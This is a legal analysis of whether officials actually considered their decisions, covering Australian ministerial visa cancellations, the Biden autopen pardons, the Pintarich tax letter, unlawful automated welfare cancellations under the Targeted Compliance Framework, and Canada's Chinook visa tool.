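Challengers rarely get a timeline like this. This one existed because the department had failed to release the men at once, and the court's chief justice ordered the department to explain the delay. The emails also showed why everyone was in a hurry. Two weeks earlier, Dutton's chief of staff had asked for urgent advice on how to prevent the men's release if the department lost. On the day, an official told colleagues not to show the minister any drafts, so he could not have started reading early.

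The court allowed five minutes for staff to print and sort each set of papers, so Dutton could have seen the Carrascalao papers from 7:42 pm and the Taulahi papers from 7:48 pm. If he turned to Taulahi's case as soon as it arrived, he had at most 30 minutes for it. That left 13 minutes for Carrascalao's case, six before the Taulahi papers came and seven after he signed the Taulahi decision. However he divided the time, he had at most 43 minutes for about 700 pages, or less than four seconds a page.

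That figure makes the case look stronger than it was. Both sets included the same 65-page judgment and general material about gangs, and Dutton had considered both men's cases seven or eight months earlier. The department's two submissions and the two draft statements of reasons totalled only about 41 pages. A quick reader could have read those at a page a minute, although Dutton also had forms to complete. The result therefore depended on whether he could rely on his department's summaries.

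The three judges accepted that a minister may use accurate and sufficiently full summaries. But in its submission on Taulahi, the department had told Dutton to record his decision "after considering all of the material", and in each case he signed a form stating that he had considered all the information before him. Officials had also written both statements of reasons in advance, repeatedly stating that he had noted, accepted or considered particular matters, and he signed them without changing a word. The judges read these words as descriptions of actual states of mind, and forming so many takes time. The department had made the decisions harder to defend by claiming that the minister had done more than the law may have required.

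The legal test was active consideration, which requires a decision-maker to engage genuinely with the material. Australian judges often call this an "active intellectual process", a phrase from a 1995 case about a minister's duty to consider submissions on an Aboriginal heritage site. In the two men's case, the court said it would not lightly find that a minister had failed the test, and that the challengers had to prove the failure with clear evidence. It took into account how much the decisions mattered to the men and their families, and that neither man had a right to be heard.

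Neither Dutton nor his chief of staff gave evidence. Under the rule in Jones v Dunkel, a 1959 Australian case, a court may draw an inference more confidently if the party who could have contradicted it fails, without explanation, to call the obvious witness. Other evidence must already support the inference. In 1996 the court had applied the rule to a minister who had only a few days to read submissions that would have taken days to read. The trial judge had adjourned the hearing so that the minister could provide more evidence, but he provided none. Dutton's silence strengthened a conclusion that the timeline already supported. The judges accepted that he might sincerely have believed he had considered everything, but they held that this belief could not make up for the lack of time.

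The US court in Albathani had refused to draw a similar conclusion from fifty appeals decided in a day. The Australian judges had much better evidence, since they knew when the papers in this case arrived and when the minister signed. They were also freer to count his silence against him. Because of the mental-process rule, an American court would have less reason to infer anything from a cabinet member's silence.

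Donnelly (2018) found the judgment paradoxical. The court held that Dutton had not engaged with the cases as a whole, but it also found that he had engaged with parts of them. It rejected Carrascalao's separate complaint that Dutton had paid only lip service to his lawyer's submission, and it relied on a sentence in the reasons to find that Dutton had considered whether to act without a hearing. The first finding is defensible because the submission was short enough for Dutton to have read in the time, and Carrascalao had to prove that he had not. The second is harder to accept because the sentence came from the same unaltered draft whose general claims the court had just rejected.

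### Eleven minutes and a recorded hour

The papers in Carrascalao were not in final form until 7:37 pm, so the minister could not have started reading the final version before then. In the next major case, the papers were ready early, but nobody would say when the minister began to read them.

Frederick Chetcuti came to Australia from Malta in 1948, aged two, and never became a citizen. He served 24 years in prison for murdering his wife. The minister, named as Dutton in The New Daily's *Dutton's bid to cancel wife killer's visa overturned in Federal Court* (2019), cancelled Chetcuti's visa in March 2017 but later agreed that a court should quash the decision. The department prepared a replacement. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), about 130 pages were on the minister's desk by 9:16 am on 14 August 2017. At 10:14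 am an official told his office that the court had quashed the first decision, and Dutton signed the second at 10:25 am.

The trial judge had needed more than 20 minutes to read one 46-page attachment, and the minister's lawyers conceded that 11 minutes would have been too short. They argued instead that the minister might have started at 9:16 am, which would have given him 69 minutes. He could not cancel a visa that was not yet back in force, but nothing prevented him from reading the papers while he waited. The appeal judges distinguished making a decision from the thinking that has to come before it.

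The trial judge held that Chetcuti, who had represented himself, had not proved the later start. On appeal, two of the three judges disagreed. The documents gave some support to each side. According to one office record, the papers were for consideration while the minister awaited notice from the department. But the department's submission had asked him to consider them after the court case ended, and according to the 10:14 email he was "now able to consider" them. In Burgess, an earlier case, a judge had relied on very similar wording to find that the minister had spent no more than 15 minutes on a cancellation.

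Two other points settled the matter for the majority. First, the minister had signed a form saying he had considered all the information provided by Chetcuti or on his behalf, but there was none, because nobody had told Chetcuti about the new decision. The majority thought a minister who had read the papers properly would have noticed the mistake. Second, the government had not called Kristin McGill, the liaison officer in the minister's office, who could probably have said whether he was at his desk and when he began. The majority drew the Jones v Dunkel inference from her absence and left open whether to draw one from the minister's. Several judges had warned against expecting busy ministers to testify, but that warning did not apply to a member of staff.

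Justice O'Callaghan dissented. He thought it likely that a minister who knew the first decision was about to be set aside would have started reading early. He also thought that the failure to delete standard words from a form was no evidence of how long the minister had spent on the file. He was probably right about the form, since people who read long documents carefully still sign inaccurate standard wording. The stronger ground against the government was that it chose not to provide a statement from McGill, when a short one could have resolved the dispute.

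The department provided better evidence the next time. Chetcuti won his appeal on the afternoon of 2 July 2019, and within minutes a different minister, David Coleman, cancelled his visa for a third time. The Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2020) notes that the decision record now gave a starting time of 1 pm the previous day. After Coleman signed, a department official asked his office to confirm how long he had spent in total, and an adviser replied that it was one hour.

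The papers had grown to more than 160 pages, so Coleman had less time per page than Dutton would have had in the 69 minutes claimed by Dutton's lawyers. Chetcuti still lost. Justice Bromberg held that time alone can prove that a minister failed to consider the case properly only if it was too short even for a cursory reading. He also rejected the government's argument that a decision is safe whenever there was enough time for proper consideration. If there was time for at least a cursory reading, a court has to look at the substance of what the minister did. Chetcuti pointed to two errors in the reasons, but the judge considered both minor. One concerned a warning given to Chetcuti in 2012 and resembled a mistake that his lawyers had already identified in the 2017 version. Chetcuti appealed again, but according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship,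 Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2021), he no longer argued that an hour was too short, and he lost on other grounds.

The recorded hour was better evidence than Dutton's office had supplied, but it was a single figure from the minister's staff. It also did not prove that Coleman had considered everything available. Chetcuti's lawyer had sent new material about two and a half hours before the decision, including an expression of remorse, and one official had warned colleagues that it was "critical". Justice Bromberg inferred that someone had probably told Coleman about the material. Coleman signed without waiting for his department's analysis, which was lawful because he did not have to hear from Chetcuti at all.

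### The High Court's warning

Examining whether an official gave a decision active consideration can take a court close to what Australian lawyers call merits review, which courts are not allowed to conduct. A judge who thinks a decision is harsh may be tempted to conclude that the official can't really have thought about it.

The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, addressed this danger in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022). According to Dunlop, in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs [2022] HCA 17*, the plaintiff was a South Sudanese citizen who had arrived in 2006 and lost his visa after a 12-month sentence for two assaults. He asked the government to restore the visa because he feared persecution, torture and death if he was sent back. An official with delegated power refused, noting that the plaintiff could still apply for a protection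 visa and have his claims assessed then.

The majority held that the official could leave the claims to that later process (Honnery 2022, *Justice deferred*). Justice Edelman dissented. The majority accepted that an official must read, identify, understand and evaluate what a person submits, but warned that labels such as "active intellectual process" need to be read in context. According to a summary by Aisles, it repeated an earlier court's concern that such labels could become "a kind of general warrant" for judges to scrutinise the merits of any decision.

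The warning probably matters less for a case like Carrascalao than for one that depends on the quality of the official's reasoning. The judges in Carrascalao had quoted the same concern and insisted that they had no view on whether the men should keep their visas. Their finding that 43 minutes was too short would have been the same if Dutton had decided to let both men stay. The risk is greater when an official had enough time and a court must look for signs of thought in the written reasons, as Justice Bromberg did. Weak reasoning may show that the official did not engage with the case, or only that he did so badly. A court that can't tell which may end up correcting the reasoning.

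### The president's signature machine

The Australian ministers signed by hand, but their signatures did not establish whether they had considered the papers. By contrast, the American dispute over the autopen, a machine that reproduces a person's signature in ink, began from the assumption that a president who did not sign by hand might not have decided.

The US Constitution says that a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature Be Affixed to It*, a July 2005 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that he may do so by telling a subordinate to add his signature, for example with an autopen. The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, relied on an old common-law rule that a signature is a person's own if someone else writes it at that person's direction. The opinion did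 not allow the president to delegate the decision to approve the bill. Barack Obama used this method in May 2011 while he was in France, having the autopen in Washington sign an extension of surveillance powers that were about to expire.

An autopen signature is therefore valid if the president made the decision and ordered the signature. If aides made the decision and ran the machine themselves, the signature has no more effect than the one on Will Wilson's letter. The two signatures look identical, so other evidence is needed to show who decided.

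President Joe Biden's staff used the autopen for many documents, including grants of clemency (pardons and shortened sentences) near the end of his term. In March 2025 President Donald Trump declared void, because of the autopen, Biden's pardons for members of the congressional committee that had investigated the attack of 6 January 2021. In June he ordered an inquiry into whether aides had hidden Biden's mental decline and used the machine to exercise his powers. Biden answered that day, "I made the decisions during my presidency." He told the New York Times in July that he had approved the clemency decisions orally, and that staff had used the autopen because there were so many.

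The newspaper also reported that, for the largest groups, Biden had approved the criteria for choosing people but not every name. When officials later made small corrections to the lists, staff put the final versions through the autopen without returning to him. This would not necessarily make the grants invalid. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter pardoned Vietnam draft evaders as a class, without naming them. If Biden settled the criteria and staff merely applied them, he arguably made the decision, but if staff had to use real judgement about who qualified, they made part of it.

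The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee published its findings in October 2025 as *The Biden Autopen Presidency*. It accused Biden's aides of concealing his decline and said the records did not reliably connect the autopen signatures to his decisions. It considered any executive action signed by autopen void unless a written approval from the time could be traced to Biden himself, and it asked the Justice Department to investigate. A congressional committee cannot itself cancel a pardon or an order. Democrats on the committee said the former officials who testified had confirmed that Biden made the decisions, and a spokesperson for Biden said the inquiry had found no conspiracy or wrongdoing.

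Both sides drew more from the testimony than it could support. By the committee's account, Neera Tanden, who had managed the flow of papers to Biden, sent requests for approval to his closest aides and did not know what happened before they came back approved. Her not knowing does not show that Biden was left out. Likewise, an aide's general assurance that Biden was in charge does not prove that he approved a particular document. Biden's doctor and two senior aides refused to answer questions, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. An Australian court might ask whether their silence strengthened the case against Biden, but the government's ongoing investigation was an obvious reason for it.

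In late November and early December 2025, Trump announced that he was cancelling everything Biden had signed by autopen, including pardons. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders for any reason, so the autopen makes no difference to those. But he cannot repeal a statute on his own, and the Constitution gives him no evident power to withdraw a pardon that a predecessor validly granted. Trump's announcement could therefore affect the pardons only if Biden had never really granted them.

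At the end of 2025 no court appeared to have decided that question. It would most likely come up if prosecutors charged someone who then relied on an autopen pardon. The presumption of regularity would favour that person, because a court would begin by assuming that the staff had used the machine as Biden told them to. The lack of a handwritten signature would also matter little. In 2024 a federal appeals court said in *Rosemond v. Hudgins* that the Constitution does not require clemency to be in writing. The prisoner in that case claimed that Trump had shortened his sentence during a telephone call. He lost because the evidence did not show that Trump had actually decided to do so.

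### What a useful record would contain

The best evidence that a president authorised an autopen signature would be a record that he personally approved the exact document before the machine signed it. For a long list of pardons, he could initial the final list. If he approved only criteria, the record would need to state them and identify who applied them. A log could record who operated the machine each time, on whose instruction, and which approval the operator relied on. The same applies to any signature that someone else can add, such as the typed one on the letters cancelling US humanities grants in 2025.

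An official's initials help show that he decided only if his aides could not have written them, and Lindenbaum wrote Mitchell's. An aide's email reporting an oral approval is weaker evidence for the same reason, though it is more convincing if several people who attended the meeting wrote down the same account that day. Biden's later statements are also evidence, since he is best placed to know what he decided, but he made them after the dispute had begun. In Overton Park, the Supreme Court distrusted explanations that officials had prepared for a lawsuit.

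A record of approval would not show whether the official had considered the decision, which was the question the Australian courts faced. Dutton wrote his signature, the date, the time and the place by hand on both December decisions, so his approval was not in doubt. To show that he had considered them, his office would have needed to record when he received the papers, which ones he read and for how long. But staff can fill in such a log as routinely as they draft reasons. A question he sent back to the department, or a correction in his own handwriting, would have been harder to produce without reading the file.

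## Australian tax letters and welfare cancellations issued by computer

In December 2014 a tax officer in Hobart sent a letter that appeared to waive more than $300,000 of a man's debt. The officer did not know he had done this, whereas the minister in the Australian visa cases knew what he was signing. The Federal Court had to rule on whether an official letter counts as a decision when nobody has reached the conclusion written in it.

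### A letter the officer had not read

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million after failing to file his tax returns on time for four years. About $821,000 was tax and about $335,000 was interest. The tax office can remit (cancel) interest in some circumstances, such as when it is satisfied that doing so would be fair and reasonable. Pintarich's accountant asked it to remit all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer with authority to decide it in the name of a Deputy Commissioner.

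The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) records that Pintarich and Celantano spoke by telephone on 4 or 5 December. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". He remembered answering, "put it in writing so I can take it to the bank". According to Celantano's note of the call, he had asked for the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charge". Both men may have reported the words accurately, since "it" could have meant the tax alone or the whole debt.

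Celantano then typed some details into a system that held hundreds of template letters. The system produced a letter and sent it from another location before he had read it. In the letter, dated 8 December and bearing the Deputy Commissioner's printed name, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. The next paragraph began, "This payout figure is inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Celantano testified that he had not expected that sentence and could not explain how it got there.

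Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him the money, and he paid on the last day. Three weeks later Celantano told the accountant that the agreement had covered only the tax and that he was still considering the interest. In May 2015 the tax office refused to remit most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. After more requests, it granted a partial remission in May 2016. Pintarich asked the court to set that decision aside, arguing that the tax office had already used its power in December 2014 and so had no interest left to consider in 2016.

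### Why the majority found no decision

All three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, as an offer to settle both the tax and the interest. Two, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, still dismissed his appeal. They held that a decision to remit interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to remit so much.

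The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, took this two-part test from a 1999 judgment about a refugee tribunal. The tribunal member in that case had plainly made up his mind, and the dispute was over whether he had made the decision final by signing it and handing it to staff. The 1999 judge therefore had no reason to consider a letter that looked final when no one had reached a conclusion. The majority acknowledged this difference, but thought the test described decisions in general well enough to apply to this one.

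The judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, and that people might find it harder to rely on official letters. But they thought the situation was "unlikely to arise very often", and noted that showing a letter did not reflect a real conclusion would usually require evidence. During the hearing, the court had itself asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue that the letter was a binding contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. He tried to add both arguments, but the judges refused to allow them because the tax office might have called different evidence if he had raised them at the trial.

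The majority's rule reflects a sensible concern. Parliament allowed the tax office to remit this interest only if it was satisfied of certain things, and nobody there had considered them. If the wording of a template bound the tax office anyway, one faulty template could cancel the interest owed by thousands of people whose requests no officer had examined.

### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr thought the majority had turned a fair description of how people usually decide into a condition for any decision to exist. In his view, that description was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and people became involved only when somebody asked for a review.

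Justice Kerr proposed that courts judge the matter objectively, by asking whether the agency was acting within its normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test. Celantano's letter passed because he had the authority to decide, was handling this request, and meant to send Pintarich a letter about the outcome. Justice Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates a letter, gets back a version with the wrong contents, and signs and sends it without checking. He added that a court order is a decision even when it does not express what the judge intended, so the judge may be able to correct it but cannot claim that it never existed.

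He also objected that the tax office was being selective. It accepted that the payment deadline in the letter was a real decision, but denied that the sentence about interest a few lines later was one. The letter might also have harmed others besides Pintarich, since his bank had seen it before lending him the money.

Under Justice Kerr's approach, an agency could still undo some mistaken letters, because it can sometimes treat its own decision as having no effect if a serious legal error made it invalid. He pointed out that the Deputy Commissioner had chosen not to argue this. An agency making that argument has to admit that it made a decision and identify the legal error, whereas under the majority's rule it only has to show that its officer was not thinking about the matter. The invalidity argument would also deal with a faulty template, which makes the dissent the more persuasive opinion.

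Justice Kerr's dissent is weaker in its factual claim that nothing should have alerted Pintarich to the mistake. The tax office sent him three statements of account between the letter and his payment, each showing a larger balance than the last. A cautious person might have telephoned to ask, though a running account would naturally show the full debt until he had paid the agreed sum.

Pintarich had also relied on the presumption of regularity, asking the court to presume that the tax office had satisfied itself of whatever the statute required before it sent the letter. Agencies normally use the presumption against citizens who suspect that nobody considered their case. Here the tax office itself proved that nobody had, by calling its own officer to say that he had never considered the interest. The majority did not rule on the presumption because it had already found that there was no decision.

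The agency was therefore not bound by its own letter because no human thought had gone into it, which is usually the citizen's complaint. In principle, the ruling could also help citizens. Someone who receives a computer-generated demand could argue that it is not a decision because no official reached a conclusion. But that person would need evidence from inside the agency, and could not simply call the officer in charge as a friendly witness. Parliament has also ruled out the argument by statute for many agencies.

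### Statutes that adopt a computer's output

A deeming provision is a statute that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Section 495A of the Migration Act lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs under the minister's control to make decisions and exercise powers under much of migration law. The minister is then taken to have made any decision that a program makes under the arrangement. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act gives a similar power to the Secretary, who heads the responsible department, and treats a program's decisions under social security law as the Secretary's.

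These provisions treat a program's output as the decision of the minister or the Secretary, much as the Carltona principle treats a civil servant's decision as the minister's. A person who loses a visa or a payment can therefore challenge the minister or the Secretary, who cannot reply that only the software was involved. The provisions also remove the obstacle that defeated Pintarich, because the output counts as a decision whether or not anyone reached a conclusion. Such a provision might have saved his case, although the tax office could still have argued that its system had only filled in a letter without deciding anything.

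The government's drafters regard such a statute as necessary. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for departments that want new legislation, states that a system needs express legislative authority if it makes an administrative decision itself.

A deeming provision does not settle whether anyone exercised a discretion. If the law requires the Secretary to cancel a payment whenever certain facts exist, a program can check for those facts, and treating its output as the Secretary's decision causes little difficulty. But somebody or something has to choose when the law only permits the Secretary to cancel. Section 6A makes the Secretary responsible for the result, but it does not establish that a choice was made. German and Finnish law mostly avoid this difficulty by not allowing discretionary decisions to be fully automated.

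In Australia it is unclear whether a program can lawfully exercise a discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, has published a guide for them which says that courts have given no definitive answer. The guide, quoted in the Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating discretions. According to OPC's *Automated decision making* (2025), Senate committees examine whether a bill would let a system make evaluative decisions, such as whether a person has made reasonable efforts. They also check whether a system would apply fixed criteria rigidly where officials should consider each case on its merits. These checks apply to bills that authorise automation, so they are less likely to catch a bill that creates a discretion in an area where agencies already use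 a computer.

### From "must" to "may"

Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised unemployed people on income support who fail to do required tasks, such as applying for jobs or attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Contracted employment providers record many of the failures as demerits, and the benefits agency, Services Australia, decides the financial penalties.

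A jobseeker enters the Penalty Zone after collecting five demerits if Services Australia then assesses them as capable of meeting the requirements. They lose one week's payment for the next failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After a third, they lose the payment altogether and must wait four weeks and apply again.

Before each of these penalties, a Services Australia officer investigated whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse. If the officer found no excuse for a third failure and recorded this in the system, the computer cancelled the payment immediately. That procedure originally matched the statute, under which the Secretary "must" cancel in such a case. An amendment that came into force on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may".

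The government's explanatory memorandum described the change as allowing officers not to cancel where the penalty would have no practical effect or was "otherwise not the appropriate response". Its example was someone who misses a morning appointment and turns up later that day. An officer who found no reasonable excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances.

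The agencies left the software and the procedure as they were. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officers did not take the extra step and that the system cancelled payments without allowing for it. An officer who thought cancellation too harsh could apparently prevent it only by accepting an excuse. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations, which affected 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, were contrary to law. Some people lost their payment more than once, and the Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) puts the number of unlawful decisions at 985.

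The deeming provision was available throughout, and it could make the Secretary answerable for a cancellation. It could not make any cancellation a lawful use of the discretion, because neither a person nor a program had exercised that discretion. The case did not depend on whether software can weigh a person's circumstances, because this software did not weigh them. Once an officer recorded the failure, cancellation was the only possible outcome.

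DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, so it had planned no change in procedure. This had some support, because the memorandum also indicated that processes would not change, and one aim of the amendment was to help officers who cancelled a payment and soon restored it after accepting a late excuse. The Ombudsman answered that Parliament had nevertheless enacted a broad discretion. No court appears to have ruled on the point, but the Ombudsman's reading is better, because an official who treats "may" as "must" in every case has not used the discretion, whatever the department expected when it asked for the change.

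### How the missing step went unnoticed

DEWR's policy staff knew that the system cancelled payments automatically and assumed that the department's lawyers knew too. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the amendment would do. The lawyers later said that the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions". In April 2021, a month before the bill reached Parliament, Services Australia asked DEWR about the removal of "must" and said that a meeting to discuss its questions was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was not intended to change existing processes. The Ombudsman saw no evidence that Services Australia raised the matter again.

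Quality checks did not find the problem either. They mostly tested whether officers were making individual decisions correctly. Both agencies believed the automated step was lawful, so a cancellation that followed the usual procedure would have passed.

A person who challenged one cancellation would have met the same difficulty. The file would have shown that an officer had investigated the failure and entered a finding, so a court that asked whether a human had taken part would have found that one had. But that officer had considered only the excuse, and nobody had considered whether to cancel the payment. A test of active consideration would have caught the error only if the court had applied it to the cancellation itself. In the second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that Services Australia's letters did not explain its penalty decisions to jobseekers well enough.

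The best evidence was the design of the system. It was enough to compare the wording of the statute with the outcomes the system allowed after an officer rejected an excuse. In New York, lawyers had needed years of detention figures to show that ICE officers were probably following a blanket policy, and those officers could always override the software. Outside lawyers noticed the Australian problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else, and the department then took almost ten months to stop the cancellations.

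| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | The amendment takes effect |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers warn DEWR that the cancellations may be unlawful |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The Secretary pauses the cancellations without a public announcement |
| September 2024 | The lawyers complete their advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman's office |
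| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary tells a Senate committee that the error may have affected 964 people |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR begins contacting the people affected |

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. But the Ombudsman thought the draft advice of March 2024 gave the department enough reason to act at once. By continuing until July, DEWR left jobseekers to bear the consequences if the advice was right.

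### What a lawful decision would have changed

DEWR accepted every recommendation in the first report, according to its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025), and Services Australia accepted those addressed to it. The Ombudsman had told DEWR not to resume the cancellations until its procedures and systems complied with the law. Both agencies were also to train staff in using discretion and to set up continuing checks that the system matched the legislation. A separate review by the consultancy Deloitte, completed in June 2025, found that nobody could give assurance about the decisions the system was producing.

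To decide whom to compensate, DEWR reviewed every cancellation and considered what would have happened if an officer had used the discretion properly. It offered money only to people who would have kept their payment. By 1 December 2025, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, it had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445.

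Those figures suggest that the missing step mattered. The department itself estimated that about two-thirds of the people affected would have kept their payment if someone had considered whether to cancel it. The reviewers knew by then that the agencies were at fault, which may have made them more generous than an officer would have been in 2022. But the department also had an interest in limiting how much it would have to pay, which gave it a reason not to be generous.

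Many of the people affected had circumstances that a careful officer would have wanted to consider. Almost a quarter had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. First Nations people made up 46% of those who lost payments, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service.

The Ombudsman found that the compensation process was neither fair nor reasonable. People whom DEWR turned down had to supply more information about events that were, for some, more than three years old, even though the agencies had made the error and then delayed admitting it. People who had borrowed money or paid penalties because of a cancellation had to make a further claim. The Ombudsman also objected to the reasoning behind the process, because the actual cancellation was unlawful even if an officer might lawfully have cancelled the payment.

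The US court in Albathani had used reasoning similar to DEWR's when the court called any lapse by the Board member harmless. That approach is easier to defend when a court is deciding whether to overturn a result than when an agency is deciding whom to compensate. The agency has to guess what it would have decided, and it benefits from guessing that the result would have been the same. In December 2025 DEWR accepted the second report's recommendations as far as they concerned the department, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

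### Cancellations in late 2026

The cancellations the Ombudsman investigated were still on hold in late 2026. In August, DEWR's Secretary, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that they would resume only once safeguards for human decision-making were in place, probably in the first quarter of 2027. The government had set aside $44 million to repair the framework. According to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026), most of it was for human decision-makers who would consider individual circumstances.

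Officers also took part in the unlawful cancellations, so adding staff will not be enough to solve the problem. Officers would need to know that they may decline to cancel even when there is no excuse, and the system would have to let them record that choice.

Another type of cancellation has already resumed. It applies to people whose payment the system has suspended and who do not get back in touch with their provider, or give a valid reason, within four weeks. DEWR paused these cancellations in September 2024, the same month it found that the system had been counting the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days too few. According to DEWR, the cancellations restarted on 26 October 2026, along with payment suspensions for refusing work. DEWR had begun inviting people to claim compensation that month.

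Far more people are exposed to this rule than to the one the Ombudsman investigated. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, reported more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause. The centre and other welfare groups that advise DEWR on the framework said the department had not answered their questions. Duggan had promised to restart the rule only after testing showed that the system would operate lawfully.

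### The planned general law

The Robodebt scheme used automated calculations to claim debts from Australian welfare recipients. In July 2023 a royal commission found the scheme unlawful and recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Australia still had no general statute on automated government decisions in late 2026.

The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025 and published a summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), in August 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that in July 2026 the government again assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for federal agencies, this time as one of five AI safety priorities.

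On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill, which The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) calls the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. The bill would require agencies to tell people when they had used automation to determine an outcome, and would give humans the power to override the computer. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own safeguards.

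Narrower rules have also been slow to arrive. The 2022 act that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's Secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, with safeguards on matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. More than four years later, the framework was still a draft, on which DEWR had consulted the public in September 2026. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) looked at the websites of 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions, and its *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* found that few disclosed doing so.

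Chaney's bill might have exposed the unlawful cancellations sooner, probably more through its notice requirement than its override power. Services Australia's officers already had the legal power to spare a jobseeker from cancellation but did not know it. If a letter had stated that a computer cancelled the payment as soon as an officer rejected the jobseeker's excuse, a welfare lawyer could have checked that process against the statute.

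## Canadian visa refusals prepared with the Chinook tool

In Australia, software cancelled welfare payments when an officer should have chosen whether to cancel them. Canada's immigration department says an officer makes every visa refusal, and no judge in the cases below found otherwise. However, the department's Chinook software arranges the information the officer reads and supplies standard wording for the refusal. Applicants have asked the courts to examine how officers use Chinook, but judges have mostly examined the written reasons instead.

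### From application to refusal

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) developed Chinook in Microsoft Excel in 2018, as applications for temporary visas increased. Officers had been losing time to slow connections and long loading times in the Global Case Management System, the department's official database, according to court testimony reported in The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*. Chinook displays the database's information in a spreadsheet, so officers don't have to move between screens. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) reports an efficiency gain of 18–30% in a sample of overseas offices.

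The Federal Court's decision in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) shows what this meant for one applicant. Fatemah Mehrara, a 38-year-old Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production workshop until the pandemic halted it. She applied to study management in Canada so that she could run such a business better. Her son applied for a visa to go with her, and her husband would stay in Iran.

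Officers receive their workload through Chinook and can see several applications on one sheet, according to the law blog Meurrens on Immigration. Module 3 of the tool sorts details such as age and marital status into columns. Officers can open an applicant's documents at the same time, and when they enter Chinook they see a warning that the tool "does not replace reviewing documents". They can also type working notes, which a user manual compares to a "post-it note", and may see warnings, called risk indicators, about trends or particular concerns.

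The officer then uses Module 4 to record the decision. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) confirms that Chinook fills in standard refusal language for the grounds the officer selects. The officer can adapt this wording to the applicant.

The officer who refused Mehrara doubted that she would leave Canada, partly because her child would be with her. The officer also wrote that the course did not show "a logical progression of studies and career". These reasons went into the official database with a note that the officer had used Chinook. Every day, IRCC deletes the material that Chinook generates.

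| Material | How the officer uses it | What remains after the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Application and documents | Can open them while using Chinook | The official database keeps them |
| Spreadsheet | Reads details of several applications in columns | IRCC deletes it, but the database holds everything in it except the working notes |
| Working notes | Types reminders during the review | IRCC deletes them |
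| Risk indicators | Sees any warning attached to the application | The database keeps the warning, or "N/A" if there was none |
| Reasons for refusal | Selects standard wording and may edit it | The database keeps the final text |

IRCC says Chinook stores no client information, to avoid creating another database of personal data. That is a legitimate privacy concern, but deleting the data also removes the notes the officer made when deciding. The final text does not show whether the officer wrote it, edited it or accepted the standard wording unchanged.

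### The separate triage software

IRCC also uses machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases, to sort applications before an officer reviews them. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, the department began doing this for visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018 and extended it to other countries in January 2022. The software can approve the eligibility part of a straightforward application. IRCC says that the software cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal, and that Chinook uses no artificial intelligence.

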